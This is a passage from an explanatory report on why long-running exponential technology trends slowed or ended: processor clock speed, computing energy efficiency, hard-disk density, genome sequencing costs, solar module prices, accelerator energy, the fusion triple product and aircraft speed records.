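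Analysts disagree on when the slowdown began. Hennessy and colleagues date it to 2003 and the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004. The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) fits separate lines to the results from each version of SPEC and finds two periods of growth that meet around 2007. It attributes later gains to faster memory, larger caches and, for some programs, multiple processors.

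### Computations per unit of energy

Computing per unit of energy has one of the longest records of any technology trend. The record starts in the mid-1940s, before transistors, and covers several kinds of hardware. MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011) reported that efficiency had doubled about every 18 months for six decades. The article called this trend Koomey's law after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, whose team had assembled the data.

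By then, the trend had already been slowing for about a decade. The original study had fitted a doubling time of 1.6 years to the whole record, and Koomey had not examined the years after 2000 in detail. When he did, he found that efficiency at full load had doubled only every 2.6 years since 2000 (Koomey, in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*). Data from AMD for 2008 to 2016 fell almost exactly on the slower trend line. Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, which he places around 2000.

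A long record made the slowdown easy to miss. If efficiency doubles every 1.6 years for 54 years and then every 2.6 years for nine, the average doubling time is still only 1.7 years. But from 2000 to 2016, efficiency doubled about six times instead of ten, which left computers about 14 times less efficient than they would have been on the old trend.

Koomey and Sam Naffziger of AMD argue that full-load efficiency is the wrong measure for most devices, because laptops and phones spend most of their time idle or asleep. They found that efficiency in typical use improved faster than full-load efficiency between 2008 and 2016. This is a fair point about batteries and electricity bills, but it matters less for a machine that runs near full load around the clock. AMD also had an interest in a measure that showed faster progress.

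### More processors instead of faster ones

Dual-core chips made sense because of the same V² term that had caused the power problem. A slower processor can run at a lower voltage. If engineers reduce both clock speed and voltage by 20%, power falls to 0.8 × 0.8², or about half. Two of these processors use about as much power as the original and can do 1.6 times as much work, provided there is enough work for both.

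The extra transistors of each new generation now went mostly into more processors, or cores. Before 2004, a generation might deliver a 1.4 times faster clock and 1.4 times as much work per cycle, which together double performance. Afterward, clock speed and work per cycle could stay the same while the number of cores doubled. Either way, the maximum number of calculations a chip could perform per second doubled, so a chart of that maximum could continue with hardly a bend. But programmers now had to divide their programs into parts that could run at the same time.

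How much they gain from this depends on Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of a job has to run one step after another, and N processors share the rest equally, then

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the second term disappears and the speedup approaches 1/s:

| Processors | Speedup if 10% is sequential | Speedup if 1% is sequential |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| 64 | 8.8 | 39 |
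| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91 |
| No limit | 10 | 100 |

If 10% of a program's work is sequential, going from eight processors to 64 doubles the number of processors three times but less than doubles the speed. Hennessy and colleagues give this as part of the reason growth slowed again after 2011.

Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size, but some users can take on bigger jobs. A weather model can use extra processors to cover the same region in finer detail, and its sequential part need not grow much. Supercomputers have relied on work of this kind. The TOP500 has ranked the 500 fastest machines since 1993, and *Supercomputer trend data* (Hatfield, 2019) counts the cores in the top machines. The Numerical Wind Tunnel had 140, and 21 years later Sunway TaihuLight had 10.6 million. That is 16 doublings, or one about every 16 months. Cores differ greatly between machines, so this measures how much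 the machines relied on parallel work rather than how fast they were.

Growth in supercomputer speed may also be slowing, according to TOP500, which suggests that a weaker market is the reason. Adding cores takes more silicon and electricity, so growth that relies on more cores also depends on buyers who will pay for them.

Graphics processors go further in the same direction. They perform the same calculation for millions of points on a screen, so designers give them many simple cores and devote less silicon to predicting what a program will do next. They also suit neural networks, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers, because different cores can work on different parts of a table.

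Chips designed for AI gain more by giving up flexibility. Hennessy lists three main advantages of specialized chips: simpler control circuits, better use of memory, and less precise numbers. Ordinary scientific calculations use 32 or 64 bits for each number, while AI chips can often manage with eight to 16. Going from 32 bits to eight lets a chip move four times as many numbers over the same memory connection. That is two doublings, and designers can get only a few more this way because a number needs at least one bit.

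### What a buyer gets for the money

Price-performance, the amount of computing a dollar buys, reflects all these changes as well as the cost of making chips. Hennessy and colleagues report that an $800 phone now performs as well as the world's fastest computer of 2000, which cost more than $100 million. A price 125,000 times lower is about 17 doublings in 25 years, or one every 18 months. A single processor became only about 15 times as fast between 2003 and 2022, so most of this gain must have come from other sources, including parallel hardware and mass production. The comparison also overstates the trend, because a one-off supercomputer costs far more for its performance than a mass-market product, and part of the fall in price reflects that difference.

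An AI chip's price-performance is the number of transistors per dollar multiplied by the work each transistor does. The cost per transistor has fallen more slowly since about 2012, so gains have had to come more from increasing the work each transistor does, through specialized designs and lower-precision arithmetic.

### One trend stops and another continues

The five facts for each trend are:

| Quantity | Steady period | Doubling time | Number of doublings | What changed |
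|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 1971–2004 | 32 months on average | 12 | Voltage could no longer fall in step, and clock speed leveled off |
| Single-processor performance | 1986–2003 | 20 months | 10 | Doubling time rose to 3.3 years and later to about eight |
| Computations per unit of energy, at full load | Mid-1940s to 2000 | 19 months | About 34 | Doubling time rose to 31 months |
| Cores in the leading supercomputer | Mid-1990s to mid-2010s | 16 months | 16 | Two counts are too few to show a break |

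All four trends depend on the same industry and largely on the same transistors, but heat affected them differently. It almost completely stopped the growth in clock speed, slowed gains in energy efficiency by about 40%, and gave designers a reason to add cores. Rapid progress ended in the mid-2000s for programs that ran on one processor, but much of the progress in neural network training came later.

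In 2004, a forecaster could not have used the ages of the two trends to tell which was about to end, because clock speed and transistor count had both been growing for 33 years, since the Intel 4004. Extending the transistor trend to 2022 would have worked well for the largest chips, but doing the same with clock speed would have predicted processors at about 390 GHz, some 75 times the top speed of the 2022 chips.

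## What happened to the trends in disk storage, DNA sequencing and solar power?

Hard disks, DNA sequencing and solar modules each improved exponentially for years, then departed from their trends in different ways. Growth in the density of data on hard disks slowed sharply around 2010 and has not returned to its old pace. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell far faster for about four years after 2007, then more slowly than it had before 2007. Solar modules stopped getting cheaper for a few years in the 2000s, but prices then fell fast enough to return to the earlier trend.

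### Thirty doublings in disk density

A hard disk stores each bit in a small magnetized area on a spinning platter. Engineers measure progress by areal density, the number of bits per square inch, which is bits per inch of track times tracks per inch. The first disk drive, IBM's RAMAC of 1956, held five megabytes. It had 100 bits per inch and 20 tracks per inch, or 2,000 bits per square inch, according to the Computer History Museum's *2014*.

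By 2025, the densest disks on sale held about 2.13 trillion bits per square inch, as Lauhoff and Shahidi (2026), in *Data Storage Trends*, reported for IBM. That is about a billion times the density of the RAMAC, or 30 doublings in 69 years. The average doubling time is 28 months, but the pace varied greatly:

| Period | Density at the end, bits per square inch | Growth per year | Doubling time | Doublings |
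|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1971 | 780,000 | 49% | 21 months | 8.6 |
| 1971–1990 | About 100 million | 29% | 33 months | 7.0 |
| 1990–2005 | 110 billion | 59% | 18 months | 10.1 |
| 2005–2012 | About 740 billion | 31% | 31 months | 2.7 |
| 2012–2025 | 2.13 trillion | 8.5% | 8.5 years | 1.5 |

The densities for 1990 and 2005 come from Scientific American's *Kryder's Law*, which named the trend after Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of Seagate, the largest maker of hard drives. The 2012 density is calculated backward from the 8.5% annual growth that Lauhoff and Shahidi report.

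Growth in disk density sped up in the 1990s, when the trend was already 35 years old and had gone through nearly 16 doublings. Older read heads used a coil, in which a passing bit produced a small current. The new magnetoresistive heads used a material whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field, so they could detect much weaker signals from smaller bits. The museum credits these heads, along with thin-film disks and better electronics, with raising growth to 60% a year. Frey and Sun's *Magnetic Nanoparticle Information Storage Applications* mentions increases of 100% a year at times during the decade.

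The row for 2005 to 2012 probably combines two growth rates. Five years of 40% growth followed by two years of 11% would produce almost exactly the same increase. This fits the DSHR's Blog post *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (2026), which dates the slowdown to about 2010 and gives growth since then as around 11% a year. Lauhoff and Shahidi's 8.5% rate starts from 2012. Both rates are far below any in the previous 50 years.

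### Why bits could not keep shrinking

Each bit on a disk consists of many tiny magnetic grains. If a bit has too few grains, its edges become ragged and the read head picks up more noise, so smaller bits require smaller grains. But heat constantly disturbs a grain's magnetization and can flip it. The average time before this happens is

t = t₀ × e^(KV/kT)

Here V is the grain's volume, K is the energy per unit volume that holds its magnetization in place, T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and t₀ is about a billionth of a second. If KV/kT is 40, the grain keeps its state for about seven years. Halving the volume alone reduces KV/kT to 20, and the grain then flips after about half a second.

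A material with a higher K can compensate. But grains that resist heat better are also harder to magnetize, and the write head can produce only a limited magnetic field. Higher density therefore requires grains that are small, stable and still weak enough for the head to magnetize, and these requirements conflict.

Manufacturers first got around this with perpendicular recording, which points the magnetization up or down through the disk instead of along its surface. This allows stronger write fields and therefore smaller stable bits, and it raised density to roughly nine times that of 2005 disks. HEPiX's *Disk Storage*, by a group of computing specialists in particle physics, puts the method's maximum at about one trillion bits per square inch. *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era* (Trantham, 2026) gives the size of a bit at that density as 51 by 13 nanometers, compared with 803 by 80 at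 10 billion bits per square inch. Seagate reached one trillion in 2014 with the help of shingled recording, which overlaps neighboring tracks like roof tiles. This adds 20% to 25% to a drive's capacity but makes changing old data slower, because the drive also has to rewrite the tracks that overlap it.

The next method was heat-assisted magnetic recording, or HAMR. It heats a tiny spot on the disk just before writing, which makes the grains there easier to magnetize, and the grains become stable again as the spot cools. Seagate was working on HAMR in 2005 but repeatedly missed its target dates. In 2019, it planned to produce 20-terabyte HAMR drives in 2020, but in January 2023 HEPiX found that only selected customers had such drives. According to DSHR's Blog, Seagate has shipped them in quantity only since early 2025, after more than 25 years of work.

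Western Digital, its main rival, tried microwaves instead of heat. In 2017, Western Digital projected that this method would produce 40-terabyte drives by 2025, but by May 2022 its plans no longer included the method. Perpendicular recording had arrived in time to replace the older method, but it reached its own limit about a decade before its replacement arrived.

The fall in prices also slowed. DSHR's Blog (2016) shows that the slowdown began in 2010, before the 2011 floods in Thailand that at first seemed to explain it. The floods stopped production at factories that made drives and their parts. By 2014, storage cost more than seven times what it would have on the earlier trend. If prices had previously fallen by about 40% a year, four more years at that rate would have brought them to about 13% of their 2010 level. A price seven times higher than that would be close to its 2010 level.

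### The forecast for 2020

Just before the slowdown, Kryder and his doctoral student Chang Soo Kim examined 13 technologies that might replace hard disks by 2020. To compare these with the hard disks of 2020, they assumed that disk density would keep growing by about 40% a year. Kryder and Kim (2009) calculated in *After Hard Drives-What Comes Next?* that a 2.5-inch drive with two disks, a size common in laptops, would by then store about 40 terabytes and cost about $40. *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), a news report on the study, gives the capacity as more than 14 terabytes.

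At 40% a year, capacity grows 40-fold in 11 years, so the 40-terabyte forecast for 2020 implies a starting point of about one terabyte in 2009. It also implies more than five terabytes by 2014, but The Register (2014) reported that 2.5-inch drives then held 500 to 600 gigabytes per disk, or at most 1.2 terabytes on two disks. If capacity had then grown by 8% a year, in line with density, a two-disk drive would have held about 1.9 terabytes in 2020, about one-twentieth of the 40-terabyte forecast and one-seventh of the 14-terabyte version. On Kryder and Kim's curve, drives should have reached 1.9 terabytes in 2011.

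The largest drives announced in 2020 held only half as much as the drive in the forecast, even though they were 3.5-inch data-center drives with more and larger disks. HEPiX lists an 18-terabyte model and a 20-terabyte shingled one from Western Digital, and TechTarget's *Enterprise HDDs hit 20 TB, boost throughput in 2020* also gives 20 terabytes as the top capacity.

The price forecast was even further off. It implied $1 per terabyte in 2020, down from about $200 in 2009. Lauhoff and Shahidi estimate that the average price across all drives fell 13% a year from 2012, to about $15 per terabyte in 2025, which implies about $30 in 2020. Yet Kryder and Kim's main conclusion, that other technologies would struggle to match disks on cost, was correct. Flash memory, which stores data as electric charge on chips, cost nearly 10 times as much per gigabyte as disks in 2009 and still cost more than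 four times as much in 2025. Disks started with such a large lead that they stayed cheaper than flash even though their price fell much more slowly than Kryder and Kim had forecast.

Later forecasters lowered their expectations, but not by enough. In 2014, an industry consortium projected growth of 30% a year and drives of 100 terabytes by 2025, with 10 trillion bits per square inch (AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014)). Disks in 2025 had about a fifth of that density. In 2019, Seagate expected 20% a year. The industry's 2022 roadmap assumed 15%, though products had achieved 8% since 2012 (Lauhoff and Shahidi's *Data Storage Trends* (2025)). The forecasters knew the technology well, but they counted on methods that were not ready to sell.

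### Hard disks in 2026

HAMR may have started to speed up the growth in disk density. In Lauhoff and Shahidi's figures, the density of the densest disk rose 18%, from about 1.8 trillion bits per square inch in 2024 to 2.13 trillion in 2025. In March 2026, Seagate (2026) announced that 44-terabyte HAMR drives were in production for two large cloud companies. The drives use 10 platters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Seagate begins shipping 44TB hard drives with HAMR tech to data centers*, which also reports that Western Digital planned to ship a 40-terabyte drive without HAMR later in the year. The older method therefore still has a little room to improve if customers accept slow overwriting.

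Seagate plans to begin customer tests of 50-terabyte drives in 2027 (Shilov, 2026, *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027*). Its roadmap to 2033 ends at 80 terabytes or more. To reach 80 terabytes that year, capacity would have to grow only about 9% a year from the 44-terabyte drive.

DSHR's Blog describes disk prices as "skyrocketing" in 2026 because of demand from AI, and Shilov reports that most of Seagate's drives are sold out through 2028. Faster growth in density may not lower prices for buyers while this shortage lasts.

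Disk density looks very unlikely to make up all the growth it has missed. If it had grown by 40% a year since 2005, disks in 2025 would have held about 92 trillion bits per square inch, 43 times as much as they did. Seagate's best laboratory result was 10 trillion, according to HEPiX.

### The cost of sequencing a genome

DNA sequencing means reading the order of the chemical units, or bases, in a strand of DNA. Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute, or NHGRI, has tracked what this costs at the sequencing centers it funds. It calculates the cost of a human genome as

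cost per genome = cost per million bases × 3,000 × coverage

The 3,000 is the length of the genome in millions of bases. Sequencing machines read DNA in short, overlapping fragments, and coverage is the average number of times they read each base. Shorter fragments are harder to assemble, so they require more coverage.

The series includes the cost of labor, chemicals, overheads and machines, with the price of each machine spread over three years. It leaves out much of the later analysis, including identifying a person's genetic variants, so a hospital would pay more for a usable result than the cost given in the series.

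Until October 2007, the centers used Sanger sequencing, which makes copies of a DNA fragment that stop at different bases and then sorts the copies by length. The machines could process only a limited number of fragments at a time. The cost per genome fell from $95 million in September 2001 to about $7 million in October 2007, halving about every 20 months. That is slightly faster than the two-year pace of Moore's law, which NHGRI draws on its charts for comparison.

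The centers then switched to second-generation machines, which read millions of fragments in parallel. The cost per genome was about $3 million in January 2008 and fell to around $750,000 within the year, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*. By the start of 2012, it was just under $8,000. The cost had halved nearly ten times in a little over four years, or about every five months.

The new machines cut the cost per base even more than these figures show. Sanger sequencing read 500 to 600 bases at a time and needed sixfold coverage, while Illumina's machines read 75 to 150 and needed 30-fold coverage. They therefore needed five times as much raw data for each genome, so when a center switched to them, the cost per million bases fell by a factor five times as large as the cost per genome did. NHGRI also assumes that the newer machines compare each genome with an existing reference,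 which is easier than assembling a genome for the first time.

The decline slowed after 2012. The cost fell from just under $8,000 to $525 in 2022, the last year in DataHub's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*. That is about four halvings in ten years, or one every 32 months, which is slower than under Sanger sequencing and slower than Moore's law. Because of the earlier steep drop, the 2022 cost was still far below the roughly $73,000 it would have reached by halving every two years since 2001.

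### Technical limits or weak competition?

The end of the plunge has a simple technical explanation. Moving from a limited number of fragments at a time to millions was an enormous gain, but the centers could make that move only once. Afterward, suppliers had to improve machines that already worked in parallel. As chemicals get cheaper, labor, overheads and electricity also make up a larger share of the total cost. If these came to $250 of a $500 genome, even free chemicals and machines would only halve the price.

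Weak competition is another plausible explanation. The series records what centers pay their suppliers, not the suppliers' production costs, and a dominant supplier can keep much of the saving from better technology as profit. NHGRI's early second-generation data cover three competing systems, 454, SOLiD and Illumina, but Illumina later dominated the market. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop Illumina from buying a smaller rival, Pacific Biosciences, and accused it of trying to protect a monopoly.

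The size of the slowdown helps to distinguish between the two explanations. If the cost of sequencing a genome had kept halving every five months after 2012, it would have been a small fraction of a cent in 2022. The actual cost was about a million times higher, which no monopoly's markup could explain. Weak competition could explain more of the gap between the actual cost and the older trend, and probably explains some of it. At the pre-2008 pace, a genome would have cost a little under $100 in 2022, so suppliers' market power would have had to make sequencing more than five times as expensive to account for the whole gap.

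Prices after 2022 slightly support the idea that weak competition slowed the decline. According to DataHub, Illumina reached $200 per genome a year after NHGRI's last figure. That is a drop of more than 60% in one year, which suggests the technology was not at its physical limit. But a supplier's advertised price may leave out labor and other costs that NHGRI includes, so part of the drop may come from comparing two different measures. As with memory chips after 2011, prices alone don't show how much of the slowdown came from weak competition.

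### Solar modules

In 1956, solar cells cost $256 for each watt they could generate in full sunlight, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. They first found a practical use in 1958 on the Vanguard I satellite, where price hardly mattered. By 2013, a module, which is a panel of connected cells, cost $0.82 per watt (Farmer and Lafond, 2015, *How predictable is technological progress?*). The price had fallen by a factor of 2,330, halving 11 times in 57 years, or about once every five years.

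The price of solar modules fell faster at first. From 1980 to 2013 it fell by about 10% a year, which halves the price every 6.6 years. That makes about five halvings, and the other six or so came in the 24 years before 1980. Solar power has improved much more slowly than chips or disks, but few energy technologies have done as well. Farmer and Lafond found no long-term decline in the price of coal over 150 years, while the cost of electricity from new US nuclear plants doubled or tripled over several decades.

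Most solar cells are made of highly purified silicon, which the solar industry had long bought from chipmakers' suppliers. In the mid-2000s, subsidies in Germany and elsewhere raised demand for solar panels faster than these suppliers could build new plants. Silicon became scarce and expensive, and panel prices stopped falling from about 2004 to 2008.

The shortage raised the price of silicon, but manufacturers kept improving their products. They made cells thinner and more efficient, partly to save silicon, and built larger factories. They also gained experience as they produced more, which Wright's law links to lower costs. The price of silicon collapsed when new silicon plants opened and the financial crisis weakened demand. Module prices then reflected both the cheaper silicon and several years of improvements, whose effect on prices the shortage had hidden.

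If a price that normally falls 10% a year stays flat for four years, it ends up 52% above the trend. To return to the trend over the next five years, it has to fall 17% a year. Solar module prices were back on the trend by 2013 and have since fallen faster than 10% a year. In 2025, Chinese manufacturers sold modules for about 10 cents a watt, less than half of what a steady 10% decline from 2013 would have given. But many of them were losing money because the industry had built too many factories, so some of this drop may be temporary, as the high prices during the shortage were.

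A forecaster who sees a pause must decide whether the price is likely to catch up. In one type of statistical model, prices return to a fixed trend line after a delay. In another, called a random walk with drift, the usual rate of decline resumes from the latest price, so any delay is permanent. Farmer and Lafond found that the second type gave better forecasts on average for a large set of technologies, so forecasters should not treat solar's recovery as the normal pattern.

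### Could anyone have told at the time?

The three cases have these common facts:

| Quantity | Steady period | Doubling or halving time | Number | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk density | 1990–2005 | Doubled every 18 months | 10 doublings | Slowed in stages, to a doubling every 8.5 years after 2012 |
| Cost of sequencing a genome | 2001–2007 | Halved every 20 months | 3.7 halvings | Halved every 5 months until 2012, then every 32 months |
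| Price of solar modules | 1980–2013, with a pause | Halved every 6.6 years | About 5 halvings | Stopped falling from about 2004 to 2008, then caught up |

Someone following hard disks in 2005 would have seen almost 50 years of growth and probably expected more. Scientific American reported that bits were becoming unstable, but also that Seagate had perpendicular recording in the laboratory and planned to follow it with HAMR. Kryder expected disks to reach a trillion bits per square inch in about six years, but they took nine. There was also good reason to doubt any predicted limit, because the projected maximum density had itself grown exponentially, as Frey and Sun note. Even in 2012, two slow years could have looked like a temporary effect of the floods.

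Observers of sequencing would have erred in the opposite direction. In 2011, anyone who extrapolated from the most recent four years would have expected a genome to cost practically nothing by 2022. Someone who extended the pre-2008 trend from 2007 would have predicted about $14,000, which is 27 times too high but much closer than the forecast from newer data. The best clue was that the speedup began when the centers changed machines. An observer could reasonably have expected a large gain from the new method without assuming that improvement would continue at that rate after everyone had adopted it.

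By 2007, solar power had made no visible progress for several years, and module prices alone could not show whether the trend had ended. The price of silicon was more informative. Silicon is abundant, and its high price gave companies a reason to build more purification plants using existing technology. The disk industry could not solve its problem after 2010 in the same way, because more factories could produce more disks but could not make smaller grains hold their magnetization.

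## Which trends ended because of cost or lack of demand?

Particle accelerators, fusion experiments and fast aircraft all improved rapidly for decades, then slowed or stopped even though engineers had ideas for going further. The next machine had become so expensive that governments and customers refused to pay for it or took decades to build it. Cost explains the slowdown well for accelerators and aircraft, but only partly for fusion, where some of the physics is still uncertain.

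### Thirty doublings in accelerator energy

Physicists use accelerators to smash particles together, and higher energies let them create heavier particles. In January 1932, Ernest Lawrence's first practical cyclotron, 32 centimeters across, accelerated protons to 1.22 million electronvolts. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN is nine kilometers across and has reached 6.5 trillion electronvolts per proton, according to *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018). That is about 22 doublings in energy. Most of the growth came from building bigger machines, since the diameter doubled about 15 times and a proton's energy is roughly proportional to the size of the ring at a given magnetic field.

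The Livingston chart plots accelerator energy against time on a logarithmic scale. Each type of machine improved exponentially up to a ceiling, and then a new type took over. Cyclotrons, for example, hit a ceiling because protons approaching the speed of light fall out of step with the accelerating voltage. Synchrotrons solved this by adjusting the magnetic field as the protons sped up. The overall trend was also exponential. *Big and Small* (2010) reports that energy rose by a factor of 10¹⁰ in the 60 years from 1930, which is 33 doublings, or one every 22 months.

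Part of this growth comes from how the chart counts colliders. When a beam hits a stationary target, most of its energy goes into pushing the debris forward, but two beams that meet head-on can use nearly all of theirs. The chart therefore gives each collider the energy a single beam would need to match it:

equivalent beam energy = (collision energy)² / (2 × rest energy of a proton)

The LHC's design energy of 14 TeV, or 7 TeV per beam, is equivalent to a single beam of about 100,000 TeV hitting a stationary target. Equivalent energy grows with the square of collision energy, so it doubles twice whenever collision energy doubles once. This probably explains why published growth rates disagree. *Performance evolution and expectations management* (2012) gives a tenfold increase every six years, while the figure in *Accelerator Science and Technology Breakthroughs, Achievements and Lessons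 from the Tevatron* (2011) implies a tenfold increase every 12 years.

In *High Energy Colliders*, Palmer and Gallardo put the growth in equivalent energy at a factor of about 33 per decade, or a doubling every two years. They expected the LHC to open by 2005 and continue the trend almost exactly. It started in 2008 and reached 13 TeV only in 2015, ten years after the expected opening, and in those ten years their trend would have risen by another factor of 33. According to Shiltsev's *High-energy Particle Colliders* (2014), collision energy grew tenfold per decade until the early 1990s, or doubled every three years. It doubled only about every ten years between 1987, when the Tevatron near Chicago was colliding particles at 1.8 TeV, and 2015.

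The United States had planned a much higher-energy collider, the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, which was to reach 40 TeV in a ring 87 kilometers around. Its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to about $11 billion in 1993, and Congress canceled it that October after spending about $2 billion. The LHC later used stronger magnets than the Super Collider needed, so magnet technology was not the obstacle. CERN saved money by installing the LHC in a tunnel it had already dug for an earlier collider.

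### Why bigger colliders became harder to justify

Accelerators became far cheaper per unit of collision energy. CERN's Proton Synchrotron of 1959 cost about 60 million Swiss francs per billion electronvolts, and the LHC cost 0.3 million, both in 2008 prices. But collision energy rose by a factor of about 1,900 between the two machines while the cost per unit fell by a factor of 200, so the total cost went up nearly tenfold, from roughly 440 million francs to 4.2 billion.

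Shiltsev fitted a formula to the known costs of 15 large accelerators, both built and proposed, which matches them to within about 30%:

cost in billions of dollars = 2√(length/10 km) + β√(energy/1 TeV) + 2√(power/100 MW)

The coefficient β depends on the technology and is 1 for ordinary magnets and 3 for superconducting ones. The energy term grows with the square root of the energy, so doubling the energy raises the term by 41%. Shiltsev also estimated what physicists could afford. The world spent about $3 billion a year on particle physics, and if at most a third went toward the next large collider, physicists could spend around $10 billion on it. The tunnel and power supply for a 100 TeV machine ten kilometers long would cost $4 billion, leaving $6 billion for the accelerator itself. At the rate for superconducting magnets, the accelerator would cost $30 billion, even if anyone could make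 magnets strong enough for so short a machine.

Known particle masses are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so raising a collider's energy from 1 to 10 TeV opens up about as much new territory as raising it from 10 to 100 TeV. *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale* concludes that exponential growth in energy brought only linear growth in what physicists could discover. If so, each doubling had about the same scientific value as the previous one but cost more. The number of colliders in operation fell from nine in the early 1990s to five in the early 2010s.

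### The fusion triple product

A fusion power plant would heat hydrogen until its nuclei join and release energy. The hydrogen has to be hot and dense, and must keep its heat long enough to produce more energy than the heating uses. Researchers combine these requirements in the triple product:

triple product = n × T × τ

Here n is the number of nuclei per cubic meter and T is their temperature in thousands of electronvolts (keV), where 1 keV is about 11.6 million °C. The energy confinement time, τ, is the heat in the plasma (hot, ionized gas) divided by the rate at which the heat escapes. A plant that burns deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, would need a triple product of about 5 × 10²¹, according to Fusion Energy Base's *Measuring Progress in Fusion Energy*.

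Confinement time is usually well under a second and is different from how long a machine can keep a plasma going. In February 2025, the French machine WEST kept a plasma going for 1,337 seconds, a record reported in the American Nuclear Society's *Fusion energy*. A plasma can last that long while constantly losing heat if operators keep heating it.

WEST is a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds plasma in a magnetic field. Soviet physicists announced in 1968 that a tokamak had reached 1 keV, more than ten times the previous best, and a visiting British team confirmed it. Other countries then rushed to build their own. The results in this table come from Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, and the doubling times follow from them:

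| Tokamak | Year | Triple product | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-3 (Soviet Union) | 1969 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | |
| Alcator A (US) | 1978 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 11 months |
| Alcator C (US) | 1984 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 31 months |
| JET (UK) | 1991 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 3 years |
| TFTR (US) | 1995 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | About 9 years |

The triple product doubled 15 times in 26 years, or every 20 months on average. Temperature rose about 140 times and confinement time about 90 times, while density only tripled. At the average pace, tokamaks would have reached the power-plant level in 1999. But progress had been slowing since the late 1970s, and no tokamak has beaten TFTR's result.

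The last record was also less useful than it looks. TFTR's plasma was at 43 keV, well above the 10 to 20 keV where a power plant's requirements are lowest, and extra heat does not make up for low density or short confinement. TFTR's energy gain, the fusion power divided by the heating power, was only 0.16. JET achieved a gain of 0.63 in 1997 without setting a triple-product record. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) estimates that a practical magnetic fusion plant would probably need a gain of at least 20.

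Sources disagree about the date of the last record. *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* (2024) gives 1.6 × 10²¹ for Japan's JT-60 around 2000, while Wurzel and Hsu list nothing above 5.6 × 10²⁰ for its upgraded version. If the higher figure is right, the trend lasted about five years longer and included one more doubling, but the plateau has still lasted a quarter of a century.

### Size, money and delays

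Larger tokamaks hold their heat longer, but they also cost more. ITER, which an international partnership is building in France, relies on its size to improve on earlier tokamaks. Wurzel and Hsu list a projected triple product of 7.4 × 10²¹ for 2039, about nine times TFTR's. Its plasma would be about 1.5 times as dense as TFTR's but less than half as hot, so the improvement has to come from a confinement time 13 times as long. Fusion Energy Base puts ITER's cost at more than $25 billion.

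Funding fell as the machines became more expensive. The United States cut its fusion budget by about a third in 1996 and closed TFTR the following year. Governments concentrated their efforts on ITER, and the partners abandoned an early design because it cost too much. In 2006 they signed the agreement to build a smaller version, expecting to produce the first plasma in 2016 and begin the main experiments about five years later. Delays since then account for less than half of the 44 years between TFTR's record and ITER's planned one. The rest is the time the partners took to agree on a machine and the time they originally expected to need to build it.

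The plateau also reflects what researchers chose to work on. JET produced a record 69 megajoules of fusion energy in 2023, but its gain was only 0.37. Wurzel and Hsu explain that those experiments were meant to test long pulses and prepare for ITER, not to set records for gain or the triple product.

Laser fusion has progressed much faster. The National Ignition Facility in California fires lasers at a container that holds a tiny fuel capsule. Its gain, the fusion energy released divided by the laser energy delivered, rose from 0.03 in 2019 to 4.13 in April 2025, which is seven doublings in less than six years. But the lasers use far more electricity than they deliver as light, so a laser power plant would probably need a gain of at least 100. The US government funds the facility mainly for nuclear weapons research, so it does not need the facility to generate electricity.

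More money might not have been enough to keep the tokamak trend going. Inference's *The Quest for Fusion Energy* argues that practical fusion power is probably more than half a century away and may never arrive. The Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026) finds that scientific and technical obstacles remain despite considerable public and private investment.

### The air-speed record since 1976

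The official air-speed record began in 1906 at 41 kilometers per hour and reached 755 in 1939, set by a piston-engined propeller plane. Propeller blades become inefficient as their tips approach the speed of sound. In 2017, the fastest piston-engined plane in level flight reached 855 kilometers per hour, only 13% more than in 1939.

Jet engines raised the airspeed record from 976 kilometers per hour in 1945 to 3,332 in 1965. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* treats the record as two straight lines rather than an exponential. The record rose by about 26 kilometers per hour each year until the British Fairey Delta 2 broke it by a wide margin in 1956, then by about 208 each year until 1965. From 1906 to 1965, it doubled about six times, or once every nine years on average, but the pace varied too much for a single doubling time to describe it well.

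On July 28, 1976, a Lockheed SR-71 spy plane reached 3,530 kilometers per hour, only 6% above the 1965 record. No crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines has officially flown faster since. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a series of engine technologies, each of which improved until it reached its limits. It attributes the end of rising speed records to a lack of "economic/regulatory will" to develop a new one.

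Some aircraft outside this category have flown faster. The X-15 rocket plane, which a bomber carried into the air, reached 7,274 kilometers per hour in 1967. In 2004, NASA's uncrewed X-43A flew at nearly 11,000 kilometers per hour with a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in a supersonic stream of air. The SR-71's record was therefore not a physical limit on flight, although neither aircraft could take off from a runway and fly reconnaissance missions as the SR-71 did.

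Heat makes each further increase in speed more expensive. The air that an aircraft brings to a stop at its nose reaches an absolute temperature of approximately

T × (1 + 0.2M²)

where T is the absolute temperature of the surrounding air and M is the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At high altitude, where the air is about −56°C, this gives about 117°C at twice the speed of sound and more than 400°C at 3.3 times. Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, could use aluminum at the lower temperature, but Lockheed had to build the SR-71 mostly from titanium, which is expensive and hard to work with.

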